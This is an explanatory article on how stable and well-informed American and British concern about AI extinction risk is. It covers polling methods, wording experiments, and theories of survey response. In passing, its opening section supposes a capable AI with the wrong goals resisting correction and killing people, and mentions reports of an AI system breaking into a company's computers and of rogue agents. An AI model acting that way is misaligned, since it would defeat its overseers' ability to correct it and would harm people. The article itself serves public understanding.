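# How Stable and Informed Is Public Concern About AI Extinction Risk?

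## What it means for public concern to be stable and informed

Opinion polls regularly find that large shares of the public, often majorities, worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Campaigners, companies and politicians cite such figures, usually to argue that governments should act. The strength of this evidence depends on who answered, what the interviewer asked, how much the respondents knew, whether they would give the same answer six months later, and how much the worry matters to them compared with the cost of living.

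AI extinction risk is the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. The main argument for taking it seriously is that several leading companies aim to build systems more capable than people at nearly every task, but developers lack reliable methods for making such systems pursue the goals they intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction and kill people, on purpose or as a side effect. Experts dispute every step of this argument. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned publicly of extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. No track record can settle the matter, so a poll can at best measure what people believe and how firmly, not whether they are right.

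Polls also tend to use looser words than "extinction". Quinnipiac referred to a threat to human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered another poll from the same month, in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. A respondent thinking of a collapse of civilisation with many survivors could still agree with either phrase.

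Concern is stable if people give roughly the same answer when a pollster asks them again months later or in slightly different words, provided nothing important has happened in between. It is informed if they understand the claim and know the main reasons for and against it. Someone who has feared robots since seeing a film in childhood has a stable concern but may know nothing about these reasons. Someone who follows the research closely is informed but may change their mind every year for good reasons.

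### How polls work

Pollsters question a small sample to infer what a whole population thinks. The inference is safest with a probability sample, in which they pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. For the May survey in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), interviewers called randomly generated landline and mobile numbers and spoke to 1,316 adults. Other organisations recruit a standing panel at random and draw each survey's sample from it. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of this kind with 1,165 respondents. About 25 percent of the households approached had joined the panel, and about 30 percent of the panel members invited completed the survey. The product of these two rates is the overall response rate, 7.4 percent.

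A low response rate distorts a poll's results only if the people who decline hold different views on its subject from the people who take part. Pollsters call this distortion nonresponse bias. They can seldom rule it out, because they do not know what the people who declined think.

Opt-in polls recruit volunteers through advertisements or through websites that pay for completed surveys. They are cheap and quick, but their errors may be twice as large on average as those of probability samples, according to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Much of the research on attitudes to AI relies on them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 and found that only 18 percent used probability samples, while 43 percent used online samples with no attempt to make them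 resemble the population. Most of these surveys were academic studies, so the national polls that reach the news may use better samples.

Pollsters of both kinds then correct the sample by weighting. Suppose that graduates make up half of a sample but only 35 percent of the population. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3, so that the weighted sample matches the population. Pew Research Center typically adjusts on twelve characteristics. Weighting can correct only for characteristics the pollster has measured. If people who enjoy talking about technology are more willing to take a survey about AI, and the pollster doesn't know how common they are in the population, they will remain overrepresented in the result.

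The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from surveying a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The multiplier 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, meaning that if the pollster repeated the survey a hundred times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true figure. Pollsters usually quote the margin for an evenly split opinion, where it is widest. For a sample of 1,000, that margin is 3.1 percentage points.

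A change between two polls is less certain than the result of either poll, because both contain error. If two separate samples of a thousand people each have a margin of error of 3.1 points, the margin for the change between them is √2 times larger, or 4.4 points. A rise in concern from 70 to 73 percent between two such polls may therefore be due to chance.

| People in each sample | Margin on one share | Margin on a change between two polls |
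|---|---|---|
| 160 | ±7.7 points | ±11.0 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±6.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±3.1 points |

The first row matters for claims about subgroups. Andrew Mercer of the Pew Research Center gives the example of Hispanic adults, who would number about 160 in a national sample of about 1,000. He also notes that a series of polls moving steadily in one direction can reveal a real trend even when no two consecutive polls differ by more than the margin of error.

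These are minimum figures. Weighting makes some respondents count more than others, which increases random error, and statisticians express the increase as a design effect. For an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey on AI with 1,330 respondents, the simple formula gives a margin of ±2.7 points. The design effect was 1.68, so the published margin was ±3.5, and the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people. The formula has no firm basis for opt-in polls, since nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls* mentions opt-in polls among those that may come without a margin.

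The margin also doesn't cover errors from people whom the sampling missed, people who refused, or people who misunderstood the question. Election results allow a check on the total error. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 American election polls with the results and found that about 23 percent missed by more than the theoretical margin, when 5 percent should have. Morris estimates that the real uncertainty is roughly double the reported figure. Some of the excess comes from guessing who will vote, which is unnecessary in a poll of all adults. But no election shows how many people actually worry about extinction, so polling errors on that subject can go unnoticed.

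Even if the margin of error were doubled to six points, 73 percent would still be well above half. If the pollster drew a probability sample, sampling is seldom the main reason to doubt such a figure, and the larger doubts are about what the answers mean.

### What an answer tells us about the person who gives it

*Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that "public opinion" can mean either the beliefs people hold or the answers they give in surveys. Two classic theories in political science explain why those answers may not reflect people's beliefs.

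In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side both times, compared with the ten expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted their third better than their first did, but the first answers predicted the third just as well. Converse concluded that the population divided into a core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answered more or less at random.

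Political scientists call a random answer like this a nonattitude. The respondent had no opinion before being asked and made one up on the spot, perhaps to be polite. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in fields such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he allowed for a small group who had truly changed their minds. People who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. He called these people the "issue public" for that subject and thought that each controversy had its own.

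Critics soon offered other explanations for the same instability. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) re-examined the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans held true attitudes, partly on the ground that a person's answers can vary somewhat around a real attitude. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people do have stable attitudes and that vague questions measure them badly. If Converse was right, some people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI had no such concern before they were asked, whereas Achen's argument implies that the concern is real and that a clearer question would reveal it.

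John Zaller's theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) takes a middle position. Its basic unit is the "consideration", any reason that might push a person towards one side of an issue. Most people hold a mix of these. On AI and human survival, one person might remember a film about killer machines and a news report of an AI system that broke into a company's computers, have had some good experiences with a chatbot, and feel that experts always exaggerate. Masaryk University's *Zaller's RAS Model* lists the theory's four axioms. People who pay more attention to an issue take in more messages about it. They resist messages that clash with their political leanings, provided they know enough to notice the clash. Considerations they have thought about recently come to mind faster. When a pollster asks a question, they answer by averaging the considerations that have come to mind.

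Some of the evidence came from a telephone experiment in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman 1987). Interviewers questioned 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June about three policy issues, such as whether government should guarantee everyone a standard of living. Half of the respondents had to say what came to mind before they answered. Almost everyone had something relevant to say, which is evidence against the idea that people without settled opinions have no relevant thoughts. About 40 percent gave reasons on both sides of an issue within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman thought at the time that one dominant consideration decided each answer, and they introduced the averaging rule in the later version of the theory.

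That version is appealing because, as *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) presents it, one mechanism explains both why answers change over time and why they shift with trivial changes in a questionnaire. The passage of time and changes to the questionnaire can both alter which considerations come to mind. A poll taken during a wave of alarming news will therefore partly reflect the news. Quinnipiac published its September figure after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and on Zaller's account some respondents would have answered more calmly in a quieter month. Zaller later stood by the core of the model in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, but wrote that his book had understated opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape and that citizens may struggle to put into words. Deep unease about machines could be one such opinion.

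### Why the public can be steadier than its members

In *The Rational Public*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1992) accepted much of this evidence about individuals but argued that the collective opinion of Americans is still coherent. Their reason was that if people's answers waver at random, answers that are too high offset those that are too low, and the overall percentage stays close to what it would have been without the wavering. Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, quotes their description of collective opinion as "stable (though not immovable), meaningful, and indeed rational".

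Their evidence was a large collection of policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. An earlier paper, *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988), counted 1,128 such questions and found that opinion never moved by as much as six points on 58 percent of them. Where it did move, the change was under ten points in nearly half the cases. Page and Shapiro traced most changes to wars, recessions, social trends or new information. Lopsided majorities were also common and answers to related questions were consistent, which suggests that people were not answering at random.

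The argument requires people's errors to be independent of one another. A slanted question or a frightening news story pushes everyone the same way, so combining their answers does not cancel the effect. Page and Shapiro themselves found that experts and commentators on television news could shift collective opinion a good deal, and they worried about the accuracy of the information these sources gave. Althaus objects that political knowledge is scarce and unevenly spread across social groups, so the collective figure can reflect some groups' opinions more than others'.

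The theory allows for a stable and sensible public view of AI extinction risk but does not guarantee one. Most of Page and Shapiro's questions were about government policies. To say whether a new technology might kill everyone, people have to judge an event that nobody has experienced and that experts disagree about. If two polls both found 73 percent of people worried, the overall level of concern would be steady, but different people could be worried each time. To learn whether individuals stay worried, a researcher has to survey the same people again.

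### Salience and considered opinion

A person can hold a firm belief and do nothing about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for example when they vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll in which 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues.

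People also answer ordinary polls without preparation. The political scientist James Fishkin and others have argued that governments should care more about considered opinion, which is what people think after they have received balanced information and discussed it with others who disagree. Researchers study considered opinion through mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people selected at random to resemble the population and brought together to study and discuss an issue.

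Fishkin's own design is the deliberative poll. Participants fill in a questionnaire, read briefing materials that set out the competing arguments, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts from different sides, and fill in the same questionnaire again. Ideally, a control group answers both times without deliberating, so that researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news events. The result estimates what the public would think under good conditions rather than what it thinks now.

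A citizens' assembly usually meets several times over weeks or months, and its members agree on written recommendations. These give a government more detail than poll percentages do. However, the recommendations come from a small group, and the organisers influence them by choosing the speakers and the question.

### The checks in order

These checks can help readers judge how much weight to give a poll figure on AI extinction risk. The early checks require only the poll itself, while the later ones require other research.

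1. Read the question, the answer options and the sample. "Concerned" is a weaker word than "likely", and "threaten" is weaker than "kill everyone".
2. Find out whether different wording changes the answer, preferably from experiments that give different versions of a question to random halves of a sample.
3. Look for evidence of what respondents know about AI and about the extinction claim.
4. See whether the concern lasts, both in the overall percentage and in the same individuals.
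5. Compare AI with the other issues that people care about, especially when they vote.
6. Look at what happens to people's views when they hear the arguments for and against.
7. Set the poll beside the results of deliberative polls.
8. Set it beside the conclusions of citizens' assemblies, and beside the history of public opinion on other hazardous technologies.
9. Judge whether the concern, as it stands after the other checks, amounts to a democratic mandate, which is a justified claim that the public has authorised a government to pursue a policy.

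## Read the question, the answer options and the sample

Published figures for the share of people who fear that AI will end humanity range from 9 to 73 percent. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so all the figures can be accurate. A reader needs to start with the question to understand what any one figure means.

### Five polls compared

The 73 percent that Quinnipiac University Poll published in September 2026 combines the 38 percent of Americans who were very concerned about the idea that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" with the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. This concern question measures how worried people are about an outcome, however likely they think it is.

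In the same month, the news organisation Politico published a poll by the London firm Public First about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17 percent of respondents chose "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate, a total of 63 percent. According to Frank Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

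Two other American polls used likelihood questions, which measure, in words or numbers, how probable people think an outcome is. In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo, covered in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*, 53 percent of adults thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Jain presented a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

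In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and their funders, asked people in Britain to write down three likely causes of human extinction, without giving them a list to choose from. It estimated from their answers that 9 percent of British adults would name AI.

| Poll | Question (exact words in quotation marks) | Answers counted | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
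| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | 73% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | "Almost certain", "significant" or moderate | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | Very or somewhat likely | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | 53% |
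| The Argument, in Jain | Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Likely | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | Three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | AI or robots, in the respondent's own words | 31 July–2 August 2024 | 1,452 British adults, online | 9% |

Journalists often change the wording again. Public First's respondents rated the size of a risk, but the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described their answers as fear, and Landymore's headline described them as terror. A person can rate a risk as moderate and stay calm about it, as most people do about driving. The 63 percent also includes the moderate answers, and without them the figure is 37 percent. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting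 Hurt?* (2026) replaced "destroy humanity" with "extinction".

Even the label "almost certain" can be read in two ways. Landymore took the 17 percent to be almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, which is a judgement about what AI might be able to do. Talking Points Memo took them to think that humanity's end was almost certain, which is a forecast. Respondents may have differed in which of these they meant.

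Public First's poll, like Quinnipiac's, followed alarming news. A researcher had just left the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down.

### Why the figures run from 73 percent to 9 percent

People can worry about things they don't expect to happen. Most homeowners with fire insurance don't expect a fire, but they buy insurance because a fire would ruin them. Extinction would be a far greater loss, so even a small probability can justify concern. When Rethink Priorities earlier asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the median answer was around 15 percent and the most common was around 1 percent. Someone who gave the median answer could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned and tell The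 Argument that extinction was unlikely. Nearly half of Quinnipiac's 73 percent were only "somewhat" concerned, which can mean anything from mild unease to real worry.

The verbs also differ. Quinnipiac's "could potentially" hedges twice, and people need only think something possible to be concerned that it could happen. The Yahoo/YouGov statement used "will", so respondents had to make a forecast. For a forecast, 53 percent looks surprisingly high, but some people may call anything they can't rule out "somewhat likely", and majorities in the same survey also rated as likely some forecasts that contradict each other.

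The wording of the outcome also matters. Something can threaten human survival without causing extinction. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, threatened a nuclear war that never happened. "Destroy humanity" is stronger but still vague. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, said he would have answered mostly as the majority did. He then played down killer robots and described a society that can no longer tell truth from machine-made nonsense, which would be a disaster but would leave people alive.

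Fewer people seem to report concern when a question names a more definite outcome. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of American liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2026 about AI ending humanity. Both figures are below Quinnipiac's 73 percent for all adults. A separate YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 41 percent were concerned. Because AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, yet it is lower than the figure for either liberals or conservatives. The timing of the surveys may explain part of the difference, but the word "AI" probably also brings to mind stories that the word "technology" does not.

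The choice of outcome may also explain why the Yahoo/YouGov figure is almost twice The Argument's, although both come from likelihood questions. The Argument polled only registered voters, but that can't account for the whole gap. If two-thirds of American adults are registered, and every unregistered adult thought extinction likely, the share among all adults would be:

(2/3 × 27) + (1/3 × 100) = 51 percent

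This is still below 53. A fall in concern between the two polls also probably doesn't explain the gap, because general worry about AI did not fall. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. The most likely cause is the difference in wording between "destroy humanity" and "go extinct", perhaps along with different answer options and panels.

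A question's time limit can change people's answers without any change in their beliefs. Rethink Priorities set a limit of 100 years, but the Yahoo/YouGov statement had none, and Quinnipiac referred only to "future" systems. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction in any given year. The chance over *t* years is then 1 − 0.999^*t*, or about 1 percent over a decade, 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. This person could sensibly call extinction very unlikely or quite likely, depending on the period they had in mind.

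The last drop, to 9 percent, comes mainly from asking a question that doesn't mention AI. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 58 percent of people named climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent pandemics and 25 percent cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. AI came just behind natural disasters. When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17 percent chose robots or AI.

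That difference is larger than it looks, because YouGov's respondents picked about two threats each, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents named three. YouGov's percentages should therefore have been lower for every threat. They were lower for climate change, at 38 percent against 58, but higher for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

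The 9 percent therefore shows how readily AI comes to mind as a cause of extinction. It doesn't reliably show how many people would worry if someone raised the subject, because respondents who thought AI the fourth most likely cause had no space to list it. The survey also dates from 2024, two years before the alarms of September 2026. But its result is similar to those of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group. When the group asked a similar open question, about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch respondents named AI.

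The same person can consistently belong to the 73 percent and fall outside both the 27 and the 9 percent. A woman might, for example, see a 2 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century and a 10 percent chance that it causes a lesser catastrophe, which kills many people but leaves survivors. Both possibilities frighten her, so she tells Quinnipiac's interviewer that she is very concerned. She tells The Argument that extinction is unlikely, because 2 percent is far from likely. She writes "nuclear war", "climate change" and "a pandemic" on Rethink Priorities' form, since she gives each of them a 3 percent chance. She might well choose "moderate" in Politico's poll.

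The polls can't show how common such people are. Comparing the figures from two polls also can't isolate the effect of a single word, because any two of these polls differ in several ways. That would require a randomised wording experiment.

### Who answered

Rethink Priorities recruited its British respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted them to match the adult population on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) tested how well such a sample can substitute for a national one.

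In November and December 2024, the researchers gave the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to two groups of Americans. One was a national sample of 1,099 people from the polling company Ipsos and other commercial panels, which closely matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other was 1,510 people recruited through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. After weighting, the two groups' answers still differed by more than chance would explain on 82 percent of the items.

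| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Has a bachelor's degree or higher | 39% | 51% |
| Not religious | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with robots or AI | 48% | 16% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Average score for perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 |

The question about banning sentient AI (AI that can have feelings or experiences) shows how much the sample can affect the result, although it isn't about extinction. The nine-point gap is about twice what chance alone would normally produce between samples of this size.

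Adjusting the Prolific sample for education, politics and familiarity with AI would not remove the gap between it and the national sample. Pauketat and colleagues tested this by splitting the gap into a part that respondents' measured characteristics explain and a part that they don't. The national sample scored 0.25 points higher on perceived threat, but based on their measured characteristics, Prolific respondents should have scored about 0.10 points higher than the national sample. That leaves 0.35 points unexplained, so something the researchers had not measured made Prolific users less worried.

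Ipsos's commercial panels also rely largely on volunteers, so the experiment compared two online sources without checking either against a random sample. Still, Prolific users saw less threat from AI than the national sample did, which is a reason not to assume that opt-in samples always exaggerate fear. If British users resemble American ones, Rethink Priorities' 9 percent could be slightly too low. It could also be too high, because people who use AI more may think of it more readily.

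Another problem with opt-in polls is that some respondents don't answer sincerely. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, describes "bogus respondents" who rush through questionnaires to collect the payments. They tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", and news organisations have had to retract stories that relied on their answers. AI could make this worse. Kennedy estimates that a fraudster with five automated accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Someone who used AI to answer surveys on Pew's own invitation-only panel would make about $22.

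Bogus answers distort small percentages the most. Suppose 5 percent of a sample are bogus and all of them choose "likely". If 3 percent of the sincere respondents think an event likely, the poll will show 5 + (0.95 × 3) = 7.9 percent, more than double the true figure. If half of the sincere respondents think it likely, the poll will show 52.5 percent, only slightly too high. Correcting for bogus answers at the same rate would lower the 53 percent in the Yahoo/YouGov poll to about 50.5 percent. The claim of a majority would then be in doubt, but the finding that around half of Americans gave this answer would still hold.

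Pew Research Center has a stake in defending its own, more expensive method, but Kennedy doesn't dismiss opt-in polls. She says they may give results similar to those of probability polls when all adults are asked a simple question. They have done badly on young adults and on rare beliefs and behaviours, such as belief in conspiracy theories. There is therefore more reason to doubt an opt-in poll about the few people who think extinction certain, or about the fears of people under 30, than one about the general level of worry. Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Some probability polls in recent elections were far off because they were poorly weighted.

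Open questions give some protection against bogus respondents, who can't just answer "yes". Rethink Priorities also excluded anyone who typed nonsense more than once. The Quinnipiac University Poll avoids most of the problem by telephoning people at random.

### Extinction and general views of AI

Wording matters less for the broader claim that Americans view AI more negatively than positively. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five high-quality surveys that used different questions and answer options, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

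How far negative views of AI outnumber positive ones depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac asked people in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives, 53 percent expected more harm and 34 percent more good. The negative shares are almost identical, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's poll. Although the questions differ, it seems that most people who chose Pew's middle answer would otherwise have leaned positive.

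Surveys can also undercount people with no opinion. In the YouGov survey about technology ending the human race, 14 percent were neither concerned nor unconcerned, compared with 2 percent on Quinnipiac's question about human survival. Respondents may find it harder to say "I don't know" to an interviewer than to tick a box on a screen.

A negative view of AI is weak evidence of a fear of extinction, since people may dislike AI because of jobs, privacy or their children's schooling. Even worry about harm to humanity is often about human misuse. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 percent may therefore have been thinking of people with bad intentions rather than AI systems with the wrong goals.

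## Check whether different wording changes the answer

A split-ballot experiment can isolate the effect of wording, which a comparison of separate polls can't. The pollster randomly divides one sample into groups and gives each a different version of a question. Because the division is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and how much alarming news they have read. If their answers differ by more than the margin of error, the wording is almost certainly the cause. Researchers call such a difference a wording effect.

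Two polls from April 2023 show why random assignment matters. On 3 April, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders calling for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" but gave no argument against a pause, and 69 percent were in favour. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April, randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of the question.

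| Poll | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | The letter and its warning | 69% | 13% |
| 7–11 April | The letter and its warning, in the same words | 61% | 19% |
| 7–11 April | No letter and no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| 7–11 April | The letter, its warning and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

In the experiment, the letter's warning added 4 points of support, which could easily be chance. Most of the 12-point gap between the 69 percent and the 57 percent must have come from something other than wording, because support differed by 8 points between two groups that read exactly the same words a few days apart. In the meantime, YouGov had moved the question later in the questionnaire and limited the sample to citizens, and the letter was no longer fresh news.

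Only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 7.5 points. The experiment could have missed a modest wording effect, but an effect of 15 points or more is very unlikely.

### Concern about the end of the human race

The same two polls included a question on how concerned people were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April, YouGov found 19 percent very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all. Another 40 percent were not very or not at all concerned, and 13 percent were not sure. These respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence and then the one about the pause, which mentioned profound risks. They also had no option to say that AI couldn't end humanity.

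In the follow-up, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to the end. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did, and asked only the rest how concerned they were. Of the whole sample, 18 percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, again 46 percent in total.

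This is good evidence that the leading questions had not created the concern, but it isn't proof. YouGov made all the changes at once and used a new sample, so some of the effects may have cancelled each other out. For example, removing the warning should have lowered concern, while asking several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. YouGov also kept the word "concerned" and the phrase about the human race, so the comparison tests the question's context more than its wording.

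Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could take "concerned" to refer to how likely they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. In its own poll that month, it asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. An estimated 72 percent worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. Negative effects include job losses and many other harms, so people should have reported more worry about them than about extinction alone. Most of the 46 percent were probably saying that they think AI is dangerous, not that they worry about it daily.

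YouGov's list of nine threats helps to put the 46 percent in proportion.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, so people readily say they are "somewhat concerned". One in ten were concerned about all nine causes of extinction that the poll listed. Some of them may have thought hard about each cause, but others may report concern about whatever a pollster asks about.

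AI ranked fifth for concern but only seventh for likelihood, with 44 percent calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity. For an act of God, 62 percent thought this likely and 42 percent were concerned, so at least 20 percent of the sample thought it likely without being concerned about it.

Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and only 43 percent were concerned. This figure should be at least as high as the figure for any single cause, since extinction by nuclear weapons or by AI is still extinction. Yet 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, so at least 23 percent of the sample were concerned about that cause but had not been concerned about extinction in general. For AI, the minimum is 3 percent. YouGov attributes the pattern to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific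 event more probable than a broader event that includes it.

John Zaller's theory of considerations explains how this could happen. "The end of the human race" is abstract and may bring little to mind, whereas "nuclear weapons" or "AI" brings up pictures and stories. Naming the threat therefore produces part of the concern. A poll that asks only about AI measures how people react to the idea of AI extinction once someone has suggested it, and some of them would not have reported any fear of extinction a minute earlier.

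### Questions on which wording made little difference

Support for a pause also held up fairly well when other pollsters worded the question differently. Rethink Priorities referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than a thousand, added that other leaders disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. It estimated that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause, 25 percent opposed one and 20 percent were neutral. AI Impacts, a research group that collects such surveys, lists a poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 49 percent supported and 25 percent opposed a "legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research". The institute campaigns for caution about AI, but its poll found the lowest support. Across the polls, support ranged from 49 to 69 percent. Whether a majority favoured a pause depended on the wording, but supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to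 one or more in every poll.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 Americans on a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People might agree with the statement without supporting what it calls for, so the pollsters asked about both and varied the order. They estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed, while 58 percent supported it and 22 percent opposed it, so the choice of verb made little difference. But both questions presented the same one-sided statement, and Rethink Priorities warned that people who endorse it may not endorse any particular policy.

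The name of the technology can make little difference too. In a 2019 report, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, described a split-ballot experiment based on a question from a European Union survey. Americans read one of three versions of a statement, which said that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed and 6 percent disagreed, with no detectable difference between the versions. However, the statement is so mild that most people accept it, which leaves little room for the wording to matter, and it does not mention extinction.

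Critics often object that anthropomorphic language about AI, which attributes human abilities to it, misleads the public. In a more recent experiment that is closer to the subject, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on services such as Netflix). Half of the texts used anthropomorphic language. For example, they described how the systems "think and make the decisions they do", while the others referred to the systems' underlying mechanisms. Before and after reading, participants rated statements about humans losing control, such as that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

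The evidence favoured no meaningful effect of the language on fears of losing control when the two technologies were combined, but it was inconclusive for language models alone. A separate group of 97 people had a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society after reading articles warning of AI catastrophes. Hou and colleagues concluded that the content of a text may matter more than its style, though they tested a single reading session, not years of exposure. They also varied what people read, not the survey questions, so their result is only indirect evidence about polls.

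### Questions on which wording made a large difference

YouGov's follow-up poll set no time limit when it asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44 percent answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. Rethink Priorities did set limits, and an estimated 22 percent thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9 percent within 10 years. The two polls also offered different answer options, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. But within the Rethink Priorities poll, shortening the period from 50 years to 10 cut the figure by more than half, so a likelihood figure is hard to interpret without a time limit.

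The figure falls further when people have to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4 percent picked AI, while 42 percent picked nuclear war. Like the 9 percent from the open question in Britain, the 4 percent leaves out people who worry about AI but rank it lower.

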